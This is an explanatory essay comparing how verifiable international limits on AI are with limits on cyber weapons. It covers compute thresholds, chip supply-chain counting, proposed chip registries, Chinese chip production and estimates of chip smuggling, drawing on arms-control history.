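# Are Limits on AI Easier to Verify than Limits on Cyber Weapons, Because AI Needs Chips and Data Centers?

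## What verification needs, and what is claimed for AI

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, hold or use. Many depend on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are complying. Since the late 1950s, states have worked out ways to verify limits on missiles, bombers and nuclear material, which they can photograph, weigh or count. They have no such method for cyber weapons, which are computer code. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also software, but developers build the most capable systems with tens of thousands of specialized chips, in industrial buildings that use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Many researchers argue that other states could inspect this hardware. If they are right, even rivals could verify at least some limits on AI.

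### What a verifier needs

Verification starts with something an outsider can observe. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles and bombers with satellites and radar, and from the late 1980s they also sent inspectors. Software is much harder to observe. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state could change the software after inspectors left, which is much quicker than building another missile. Negotiators have often dealt with this sort of problem by limiting something visible in place of what worried them. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever they carried, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check.

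The object also needs a unit in which to set the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The verifier must then tell what is forbidden from what is permitted. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service, gives the 2002 Moscow Treaty as an example of failure, because it limited American and Russian strategic warheads without an agreed definition of them. Each side declared whatever number it chose to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure. The 1979 SALT II treaty, by contrast, required bombers that could carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles to have "externally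 observable differences" from those that could not. Instruments can sometimes distinguish weapons that look alike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. The paper concludes that no comparable measurement would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

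Finally, the evidence has to arrive in time to act on it. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb parts, and it plans its inspections around these estimates. The shortest is seven to ten days, for plutonium metal, and the longest is three to twelve months, for low-enriched uranium. American officials have applied a similar test to whole treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, they called a treaty verifiable if they were confident of detecting "militarily significant violations" in time to offset the threat. This test does not require detecting every violation, a standard no treaty has ever met.

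### Weights, training, inference and compute

A current AI model is stored as a file of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine the model's output for any input. During training, a program works through vast amounts of data, much of it text from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a language model learns to predict text. Later stages make it more useful. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

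Compute means both the processing power used to train and run AI and the hardware that supplies it. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, which skilled people are needed to combine. More compute has reliably produced better models, and the amount used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 on. A single training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but most AI compute goes to inference, the process of producing answers, because so many people want them.

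### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They find that compute has four properties that the other inputs to AI lack.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs so much equipment. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Ideas are harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and every chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces.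 Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use.

The paper rates each input and the resulting trained model on all four properties, based on its authors' judgment rather than measurement.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
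| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row is a problem for arms control because states fear the model itself, which is about as hard to detect as the data and algorithms behind it. Compute is a stand-in for the model, much as missiles were a stand-in for warheads.

In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists that advises the Secretary-General, restated the case in *Verification of Frontier AI*. The report keeps the four properties and puts another ahead of them, that compute is necessary. This matters because visible chips would be of little use to a verifier if developers could do without them. The Board was more cautious about the methods of verification. Developers can avoid checks that depend on a chip's location by renting data center capacity in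 another country. Experts' estimates of what it would take to build verification between states into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### From chips to FLOP

A treaty might set its limit in FLOP, but what an inspector sees is chips. One formula connects the two:

total FLOP = chips × FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on a real job. Because chips differ, it helps to express any collection of them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 bits). At 40% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it yields

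10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. To reach that total in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents. With 10,000 the same run takes some 290 days, and with 1,000 it takes nearly eight years. So a limit on the size of a training run also roughly limits the size of the facility, though a violator willing to wait longer can use fewer chips. These estimates assume a particular utilization and precision. Halving the utilization doubles the number of chips required, and training at lower precision gets more operations per second out of each chip.

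The verifier can also use the formula to set a deadline, as the IAEA does with conversion times for plutonium. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Evidence that arrives in the second month is too late to stop the run, and someone may already have copied the resulting file.

### The argument and its weak points

The case that limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons rests on four premises:

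1. Dangerous AI needs a large amount of compute.
2. A large amount of compute is visible from outside.
3. A verifier can tie visible compute to a rule, and so tell whether a party is keeping it.
4. Cyber weapons have no comparable physical input.

The conclusion is easier to defend than it may look because it is comparative. A regime for AI could miss a good deal and still do better than anything available for cyber weapons. Lamberth and Scharre think restrictions on large-scale compute could tolerate some leakage, because chips are useful to a violator only in large numbers.

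Better algorithms threaten the premise that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a capability becomes harder to detect as the compute it requires falls, but argues that each year's best models will still need the most hardware, so only a small number of actors will build them. Tracking compute therefore still works well if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but poorly if it lies in some fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, which takes less compute every year. Specialized models are already a problem. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, an amount that 29 H100-equivalents could perform in 100 days by the formula above.

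The premise that compute is visible is weaker if a state tries to hide its facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but that detection gets sharply worse below that size. If a state did try, the paper cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster at the upper end of that range would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

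Several objections challenge the premise that a verifier can tie compute to a rule. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that locating a data center falls far short of determining what goes on inside it. They add that a party might verifiably keep a technical rule, such as a cap on training operations, without addressing the danger behind it. *When the world's at stake* (2026), in the magazine War on the Rocks, compares AI with biology, where weapons and ordinary industry use the same processes and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection regime. Frontier compute falls somewhere between biology and the easier cases in how hard it is to verify, since a training cluster is at least plainly an industrial installation.

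Inference raises a separate difficulty for the same premise. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. A rule that counts only training operations would leave out this computation, even though the chips doing it may be in plain view.

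The premise about cyber weapons is probably the safest of the four, though AI itself could weaken it. Sastry and colleagues foresaw that capable models might design sophisticated computer viruses. If states came to make most of their cyber weapons with large AI models, those weapons would have a physical input, at least until copies of the models spread.

### Limits on building, holding and using

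How well the argument works depends on what an agreement limits. The ban on anti-personnel mines covers developing, producing and stockpiling them, New START capped the number of weapons each side could have, and other agreements restrict only what armies do in war.

The simplest limit on building AI models is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that a party may not exceed, or may exceed only after declaring the run. The four properties of compute help most with limits on training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024) ask in effect how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, using a cap on pretraining compute as a working example. They would rather restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case, but they judge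 that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss such a rule in detail. The size of a training run is a proxy for dangerous development, and an inspector with enough access could check it.

A limit on holding models would forbid a party to possess certain weights. Monitoring compute is almost no help in verifying such a limit, because storing a model takes no AI chips, only the kind of storage every office has. An inspector might establish that a state never trained a forbidden model, but not that it never obtained a copy of someone else's.

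Limits on using models fall in between, and how easy they are to verify depends on the scale of use. Serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips in data centers, so a verifier has much the same evidence as for training. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, and Sastry and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find the computers running it. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their proposals mainly to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. They acknowledge this limitation, since a frontier model may be dangerous without mass deployment and a small system may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

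For agreements that do depend on watching every copy of a model, one promising approach, according to Scher and Thiergart, is security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data center that inspectors monitor closely. The verifier would then have a building to watch again, but only for models whose weights have not already left it.

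## Why limits on cyber weapons have little physical to inspect

Anyone trying to verify a limit on cyber weapons has no such building to inspect. Cyber weapons are code that attackers use to get into someone else's system and steal, alter or destroy something there. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, divides them into three parts: a propagation method that gets the code to its target, an exploit that takes advantage of a flaw in the target's software or hardware, and a payload that does the damage. The attackers behind Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, first infected an employee's private computer by email. The employee then unknowingly carried the code into the plant on a USB drive that an inspector could have held without noticing anything unusual.

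### What an inspector would find

Stored code gives off no signal that an outsider could observe. When a missile silo's hatch opens, a launch is probably close, but Burgers and Robinson (2018) write in *Keep Dreaming* that there is "no digital equivalent of a missile silo's hatch". Because officials can quickly copy code from one machine to another, Roguski thinks inspectors searching for a weapon would need access to the entire government network, which no state would accept. Even with that access, they might miss a weapon stored in a hidden volume, an encrypted file that looks like empty disk space to anyone without the right software and password (Reinhold and Reuter 2024, *Verification in Cyberspace*).

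There is also no useful unit for setting a limit. One copy of a program does as much as a thousand, and a party that deletes its copies in front of an inspector may have kept another elsewhere. Counting different weapons would be little more useful. According to Borghard and Lonergan's *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), some work only against one particular system, and only if the attacker already has a way in. A hundred such tools might worry a rival less than one that could shut down its power grid.

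Forbidden code is difficult to tell from permitted code because defenders need the same tools as attackers. In penetration testing, for example, companies pay specialists to attack their networks and find the weak points before someone else does. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give the example of Nmap, an open-source program that attackers and defenders both use to scan networks for weaknesses. Finding such tools on a military computer would not prove a violation. Software written only for attack would be better evidence, but Reinhold and Reuter note that most attacks, even those presumed to come from states, use off-the-shelf tools.

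Evidence also tends to come late. Attackers particularly value zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and so cannot fix. Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study in which zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, several times the longest warning period in the IAEA's planning. Even after an attack, the victim may blame the wrong party. Burgers and Robinson recount that when four teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel broke into US government systems during the Clinton presidency, officials suspected Iraq. Governments have since become better at tracing attacks, though some are much better than others.

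### Inspection can destroy the weapon

To inspect a cyber weapon, someone has to read its code, and a rival that knows the code can fix the flaw it exploits and update its security software to recognize the payload. Counting a missile does not stop it from working. Roguski considers this the main problem with any inspection regime for cyber weapons. Governments already face a similar problem when they decide whether to tell software makers about the flaws they find. Even states with disclosure policies report only about 90% of these flaws and presumably keep the rest for their own use. In 2017 the White House cybersecurity coordinator described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

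Benincasa (2026) argues in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* that if disclosure destroys an exploit's value, governments can disarm to a limited extent by reporting more flaws. Most would do so through domestic rules rather than a treaty, and outsiders could not check which flaws they had held back.

Cryptography might solve part of the problem. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states compare their stockpiles of exploits without revealing them. Each state describes its exploits in a standard format, giving the type of weakness, the affected product and the vulnerable function. A technique called multi-party computation then looks for matches while keeping every entry secret. A state that learns a rival holds the same exploit has less reason to keep it, since the exploit may no longer work against that rival and the flaw also endangers the state's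 own computers. But the system can match only the exploits that states choose to enter, and it does nothing about an exploit that only one state has, which is the kind most worth hiding. It can also miss a match if two states describe the same flaw differently.

### Why there is no treaty

Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why states have no cyber arms control agreements. First, states cannot measure each other's strength. Hackers' skill is easier to judge than their code, but a treaty could hardly limit skill, especially when much of it is outside government. Second, states cannot predict the military effect of new techniques, which appear with little warning, whereas nuclear innovations took years and outsiders could often watch them. Third, states would struggle to monitor compliance. Fourth, a state that discovered a violation would have to convince the other parties of it and choose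 a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event.

Their point about monitoring is the most relevant to the comparison with AI. Cold War satellites took pictures from orbit without touching anything, but the closest equivalent in cyberspace is breaking into the other side's networks. A state that notices the intrusion may not know whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying for another purpose or preparing an attack, and may escalate in response. Monitoring could then cause the kind of crisis that arms control is meant to prevent.

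Diplomacy has produced few limits on cyber weapons. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations, but the United States consistently opposed them. A 2015 agreement between the United States and China dealt narrowly with industrial espionage. In 2021 UN members agreed on norms for state-sponsored attacks, but the norms are not binding and, as Vaynman and Volpe note, contain no verification measures. The UN adopted a convention against cybercrime in 2024 and set up a permanent cybersecurity mechanism in 2025, but Sheptukhina (2026) argues that neither overcomes the structural differences between cyber and nuclear arms control.

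Verification problems cannot fully explain the lack of a treaty on cyber weapons, however. Nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, so states could have signed a cyber treaty without verification. The United States may have opposed one as much to keep useful weapons as out of concern about catching cheats. The missing treaty is therefore weaker evidence of a verification problem than the technical obstacles are.

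### Which older methods carry over

Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rely on a few kinds of rule that inspectors can check: limits on where items may be, how many a party may have, how they move in trade, or how high some measured property may go. Reinhold and Reuter find that most of these fail for code. Limits on location mean little when a cloud service can split a file among machines in several places. Limits on number fail because code can be copied. Tracing trade fails because civilian and military buyers use the same products, and because code can cross a border in almost any form. Burgers and Robinson recall that when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, opponents published the source code of one program as a book and printed an algorithm on a T-shirt.

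Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds carry over best, because they limit the extent of an activity and not the mere possession of a tool. They list several things that inspectors could measure from outside a computing facility:

- its power supply and consumption
- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces
- its network bandwidth and connections to other networks
- the number of staff it needs for maintenance

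Such measurements are hard to fake, and over time they show when a state is building up a site. The security firm Mandiant cited the growth of network infrastructure around a suspected site as evidence that a Chinese army hacking unit worked there.

To learn what a facility is doing, monitors could log the sender, recipient, size and time of each connection, like the information on an envelope. They could also look for anonymizing services such as Tor and for attempts to exploit known flaws. Each log entry would carry a cryptographic signature based on the earlier entries, so any later change would be detectable. Most of the necessary tools already exist, since companies use them to protect their own networks.

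Inspectors can learn more about AI training than about cyber weapons by measuring power and cooling. A very large training run needs a lot of power, so a low reading is good evidence that none is under way. A team writing cyber weapons can work in an ordinary office, so a low reading rules out very little, and a high one may only reflect ordinary computing, such as storing email. Traffic logs are more informative, but Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that monitors cannot directly detect the use of zero-days, and that attackers can disguise even known exploits. Analysts could search old logs again once a flaw became public, perhaps years later. But logs only record weapons in use, so they would not reveal one stored on a computer with no network connection.

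### Distinguishability and integration

Nuclear plants are dual-use too, and states still let inspectors into them. Vaynman and Volpe classify two dozen military technologies on two variables to try to explain why some dual-use technologies allow inspection and others do not.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs closer access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, close access is dangerous because inspectors will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. States can often manage one of these problems, but a technology with both falls into what the paper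 calls a "dead zone", where a treaty would need inspections too revealing for any party to allow.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, before 1970 | Low | Low | Low | Talks on a missile freeze failed |
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | High | Low | Low | Several treaties limiting missiles |
| Chemicals | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
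| Biotechnology, from 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without verification |
| Cyber weapons | Low | High | High | No treaty |

Limits on missiles became easier to verify as missiles and space rockets grew more distinct. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

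Biotechnology and chemicals have the same scores but different outcomes. The chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, with few secrets left to protect, and governments persuaded it to accept inspections. Biotechnology firms had new research to guard and opposed inspections. The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left verification out, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors. The Soviets then broke the treaty in ways that other states found hard to detect. The outcome therefore depends on how valuable the secrets are as well as on the two variables, and the scores themselves rest on an interpretation of each case.

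Limits on cyber weapons are hard to verify. Banks and armies use similar tools, and an inspector searching a network for forbidden code would also see how that network works.

### The physical base of cyber forces

Cyber forces do have some physical existence, because a strategic campaign takes an organization, even if a teenager with a laptop can cause trouble. Many governments have cyber commands, and Burgers and Robinson note that large arms manufacturers, including General Dynamics and BAE Systems, have cyber departments. Benincasa describes brokers who buy exploits from researchers and sell them to state agencies, using contracts and vetting buyers. The best researchers are concentrated in certain regions and institutions. Intelligence services can learn a lot by watching these people and organizations, and a treaty could in principle cap a cyber command's staff or its budget for buying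 exploits.

Such a cap would not limit much. Finding flaws to exploit is nearly the same work as finding flaws to fix, and a single researcher may report some, sell others and keep the rest. A government could also move staff from a capped command to a contractor. The totals would also be a poor guide to danger, because one zero-day in widely used software can be more useful to an attacker than a hundred extra analysts. Benincasa concludes that the work is hard to constrain or tie to a place because it depends mainly on skill rather than physical infrastructure.

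The historian John Maurer is more hopeful. In *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), he recalls that nuclear verification once looked impossible too. In 1946 the United States saw so little chance of catching cheats that it proposed an international authority to control uranium from the mine onward. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Over the following decades, governments built satellites, seismic sensors and the organizations to run them. They also had to establish that a satellite could legally pass over another country. In 1963 seismographs still could not reliably detect small underground explosions, so that year's test ban left out underground tests. A treaty covering all tests followed only in 1996.

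This is a good reason not to call cyber verification permanently impossible, but the parallel is weak. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so better instruments were bound to help detect it, but a stored exploit produces no comparable signal. Vaynman and Volpe also find that missile limits became easier to verify partly because the missiles themselves had changed, independently of any improvement in satellites. Reinhold and Reuter make a better case for optimism by arguing that people designed cyberspace and could redesign it to be more transparent. But a redesign would need the cooperation of the states being monitored, and those states could still keep weapons offline.

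### The standard for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, like cyber weapons. Their forecast is about limits on military AI, under which inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A compute threshold avoids that problem if it applies to every large training run, regardless of who conducts it or why. Integration would still be a problem, because the same data centers may hold commercial and military secrets.

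Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks applies to AI, argue that arms control is rare because access that reveals compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. States have not solved this problem for cyber weapons. Limits on AI will be easier to verify if outsiders can detect a serious violation without the violator's help, or with access the violator could tolerate.

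## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

A verifier can start counting AI chips before a suspected violator receives them. Most of the supply passes through a few companies, and each of them already records what it buys and sells. A verifier who could see all those records would have a good idea of how much compute a state had, without entering its territory.

### From lithography to servers

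Production starts with lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it also installs and services them, so a monitor could learn from one company which factories can make the most advanced chips. The monitor would still miss some factories that make AI chips, because somewhat less advanced ones can be made on older machines, as China does.

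TSMC then makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on silicon wafers. Counting wafers is a poor way to track AI chips, because phones and PCs need them too. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. A monitor would also have to identify the real customer. In 2024 the Chinese company Huawei got around US export controls by buying roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

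High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are better places to count, because nearly all the output of both goes into AI chips. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it for leading AI chips. TSMC does the advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the logic. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers took almost the entire world supply of HBM, and they take 80–85% of TSMC's packaging capacity.

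Comparing counts from different steps can also reveal discrepancies. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains eight stacks of HBM. If a packaging plant takes in 8 million stacks and ships 900,000 of these chips, its managers have to account for the remaining 800,000 stacks. The stacks may be defective or still in the warehouse, or someone may have used them in chips sold off the books. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a rough version of this check, which compares the parts needed for estimated chip sales with other analysts' supply figures.

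Chips are harder to track after packaging. Server makers such as Supermicro build them into machines and sell the machines, often through distributors. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on. A monitor would need serial numbers and delivery addresses from every company along the way, and someone would then have to inspect the data center.

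### How a registry would work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction. Every chip would have a unique ID, either digital or physically added during production. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, so the registry would always list each chip's current owner, whom inspectors could question if the chip were missing.

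Someone still has to compare the entries with real chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, servers in known places could send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

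*How to Catch a GPU* favors tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, a verifier has to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement starts. The paper predicts that chip tracking would still work if the agreement had to cover much smaller clusters, although stealing enough chips in transit would get easier. Existing proposals set the smallest cluster to monitor at anywhere from 16 H100s to about 1,000.

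### Chips that China makes itself

A registry based on the records of TSMC and its suppliers would miss much of what China now produces. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The chips are slow by current standards, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship this year.

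Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about 750,000 of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms either stockpiled before US export controls took effect or smuggled in 2025. About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled this year. Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenues.

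On these numbers, a monitor with full access to the three foreign HBM makers would have missed about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips. This matters less for a limit on training than the share suggests, because Huawei designed the missed chips, which have slower memory, for one stage of inference. How much the full 880,000 H100-equivalents matter also depends on the rule. They won't bring China level with the United States, but they could perform 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at the 40% utilization assumed earlier.

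Outside estimates of Chinese production also disagree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. But a hundred times Epoch AI's figure for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is shipping now, so the two estimates must use very different baselines. A verifier would need figures from inside the Chinese factories to resolve the disagreement.

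Those factories will matter more each year. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers. In September Huawei said a chip planned for late 2027 would be ready in the first quarter, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma's (2026) article in the state-run Global Times. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1 million H100-equivalents a year in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, output could rise to 12 to 18 million in 2030.

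Chinese chips can still be counted. China's chip and memory plants are large and well known, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other outside evidence to estimate that one site running on Ascend chips has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. But while the United States and its partners can collect most of the records on chips from Taiwan themselves, they need China's consent to get the records on chips from Shanghai.

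### How chips compare with fissile material

Nuclear inspections are the model for this kind of accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both elements are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare how much material they hold and where, and inspectors check those declarations against their own measurements.

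AI chips are also scarce and extremely hard to make, but they give off no distinctive signal. A radiation detector at a port can help find smuggled plutonium, but a crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of any other servers.

Mass civilian use is a less obvious problem. Nuclear material has civilian uses too, but reactor fuel needs months of processing before it could go into a bomb. A company can use an AI chip to answer customers' questions one day and for a forbidden training run the next, without converting it, so a verifier learns less from locating a chip than from locating a kilogram of uranium. The quantities also make verification harder. The 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, perhaps the closest equivalent to the IAEA's "significant quantity", are only about 0.15% of the world's stock.

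Chips are the easier case in one respect, because they age. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a hidden stock soon becomes small compared with what others have. But aging doesn't help with a fixed threshold, because old chips can still reach it as well as they ever could.

Chips and plutonium also have a more basic property in common, since a given piece of either can be in only one place. A dealer who sells a chip no longer has it, so purchases, sales and stocks should add up, and when they don't, something is missing. Accounts of cyber weapons wouldn't have to balance, because a dealer can keep a copy of an exploit and sell it again.

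A chip registry can only list chips that someone has reported, so its accounts could balance even if undeclared chips exist. The IAEA's early inspections had the same weakness. Baker reports that they focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under inspection, governments greatly strengthened the system, making it easier to investigate suspicious sites. The stronger system had no known major failures by 2023. Baker nevertheless thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale training would pose no worse problems than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing cheap, secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and most of these methods are still unfinished.

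### How much outsiders can count now

Without a registry, researchers have to work from public records. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

The 20.2 million chips must be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world total. In this unit, one new chip can count as two or more, and an old one as a fraction. Epoch AI also converts chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, whereas the definition used so far uses 16-bit, but the two methods give nearly the same result for the Nvidia chips that smugglers mostly deal in.

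On April 15, Epoch AI (2026) also lowered its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice. The 20.2 million figure appears to predate this correction. If so, the share traced to a named company rises from 78% to about 82%, and the unexplained remainder falls to well under 3 million.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips rather than tracing them directly. It starts with the revenue that chip companies report, then divides the chips among owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. Nobody has counted the chips, so a spreadsheet error could add a million H100-equivalents that don't exist, enough for about 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the same data to argue that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most on the order of a million chips. This rough bound is useful,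 but its accuracy depends on the underlying estimates.

Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips or where they are, which a verifier would want to know. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Chinese companies can legally rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately estimates from customs and production records that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Nearly all of these figures come from one group without access to company books. Governments that could demand the books should be able to make much better estimates.

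### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how chip counting works when the recipient does not want its chips counted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

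Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow from both ends. For the first estimate, it listed a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips may not all have gone to China. A registry would make this kind of comparison between deliveries and stocks routine.

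Epoch AI then discounted the cases, because courts have not tested most of the allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

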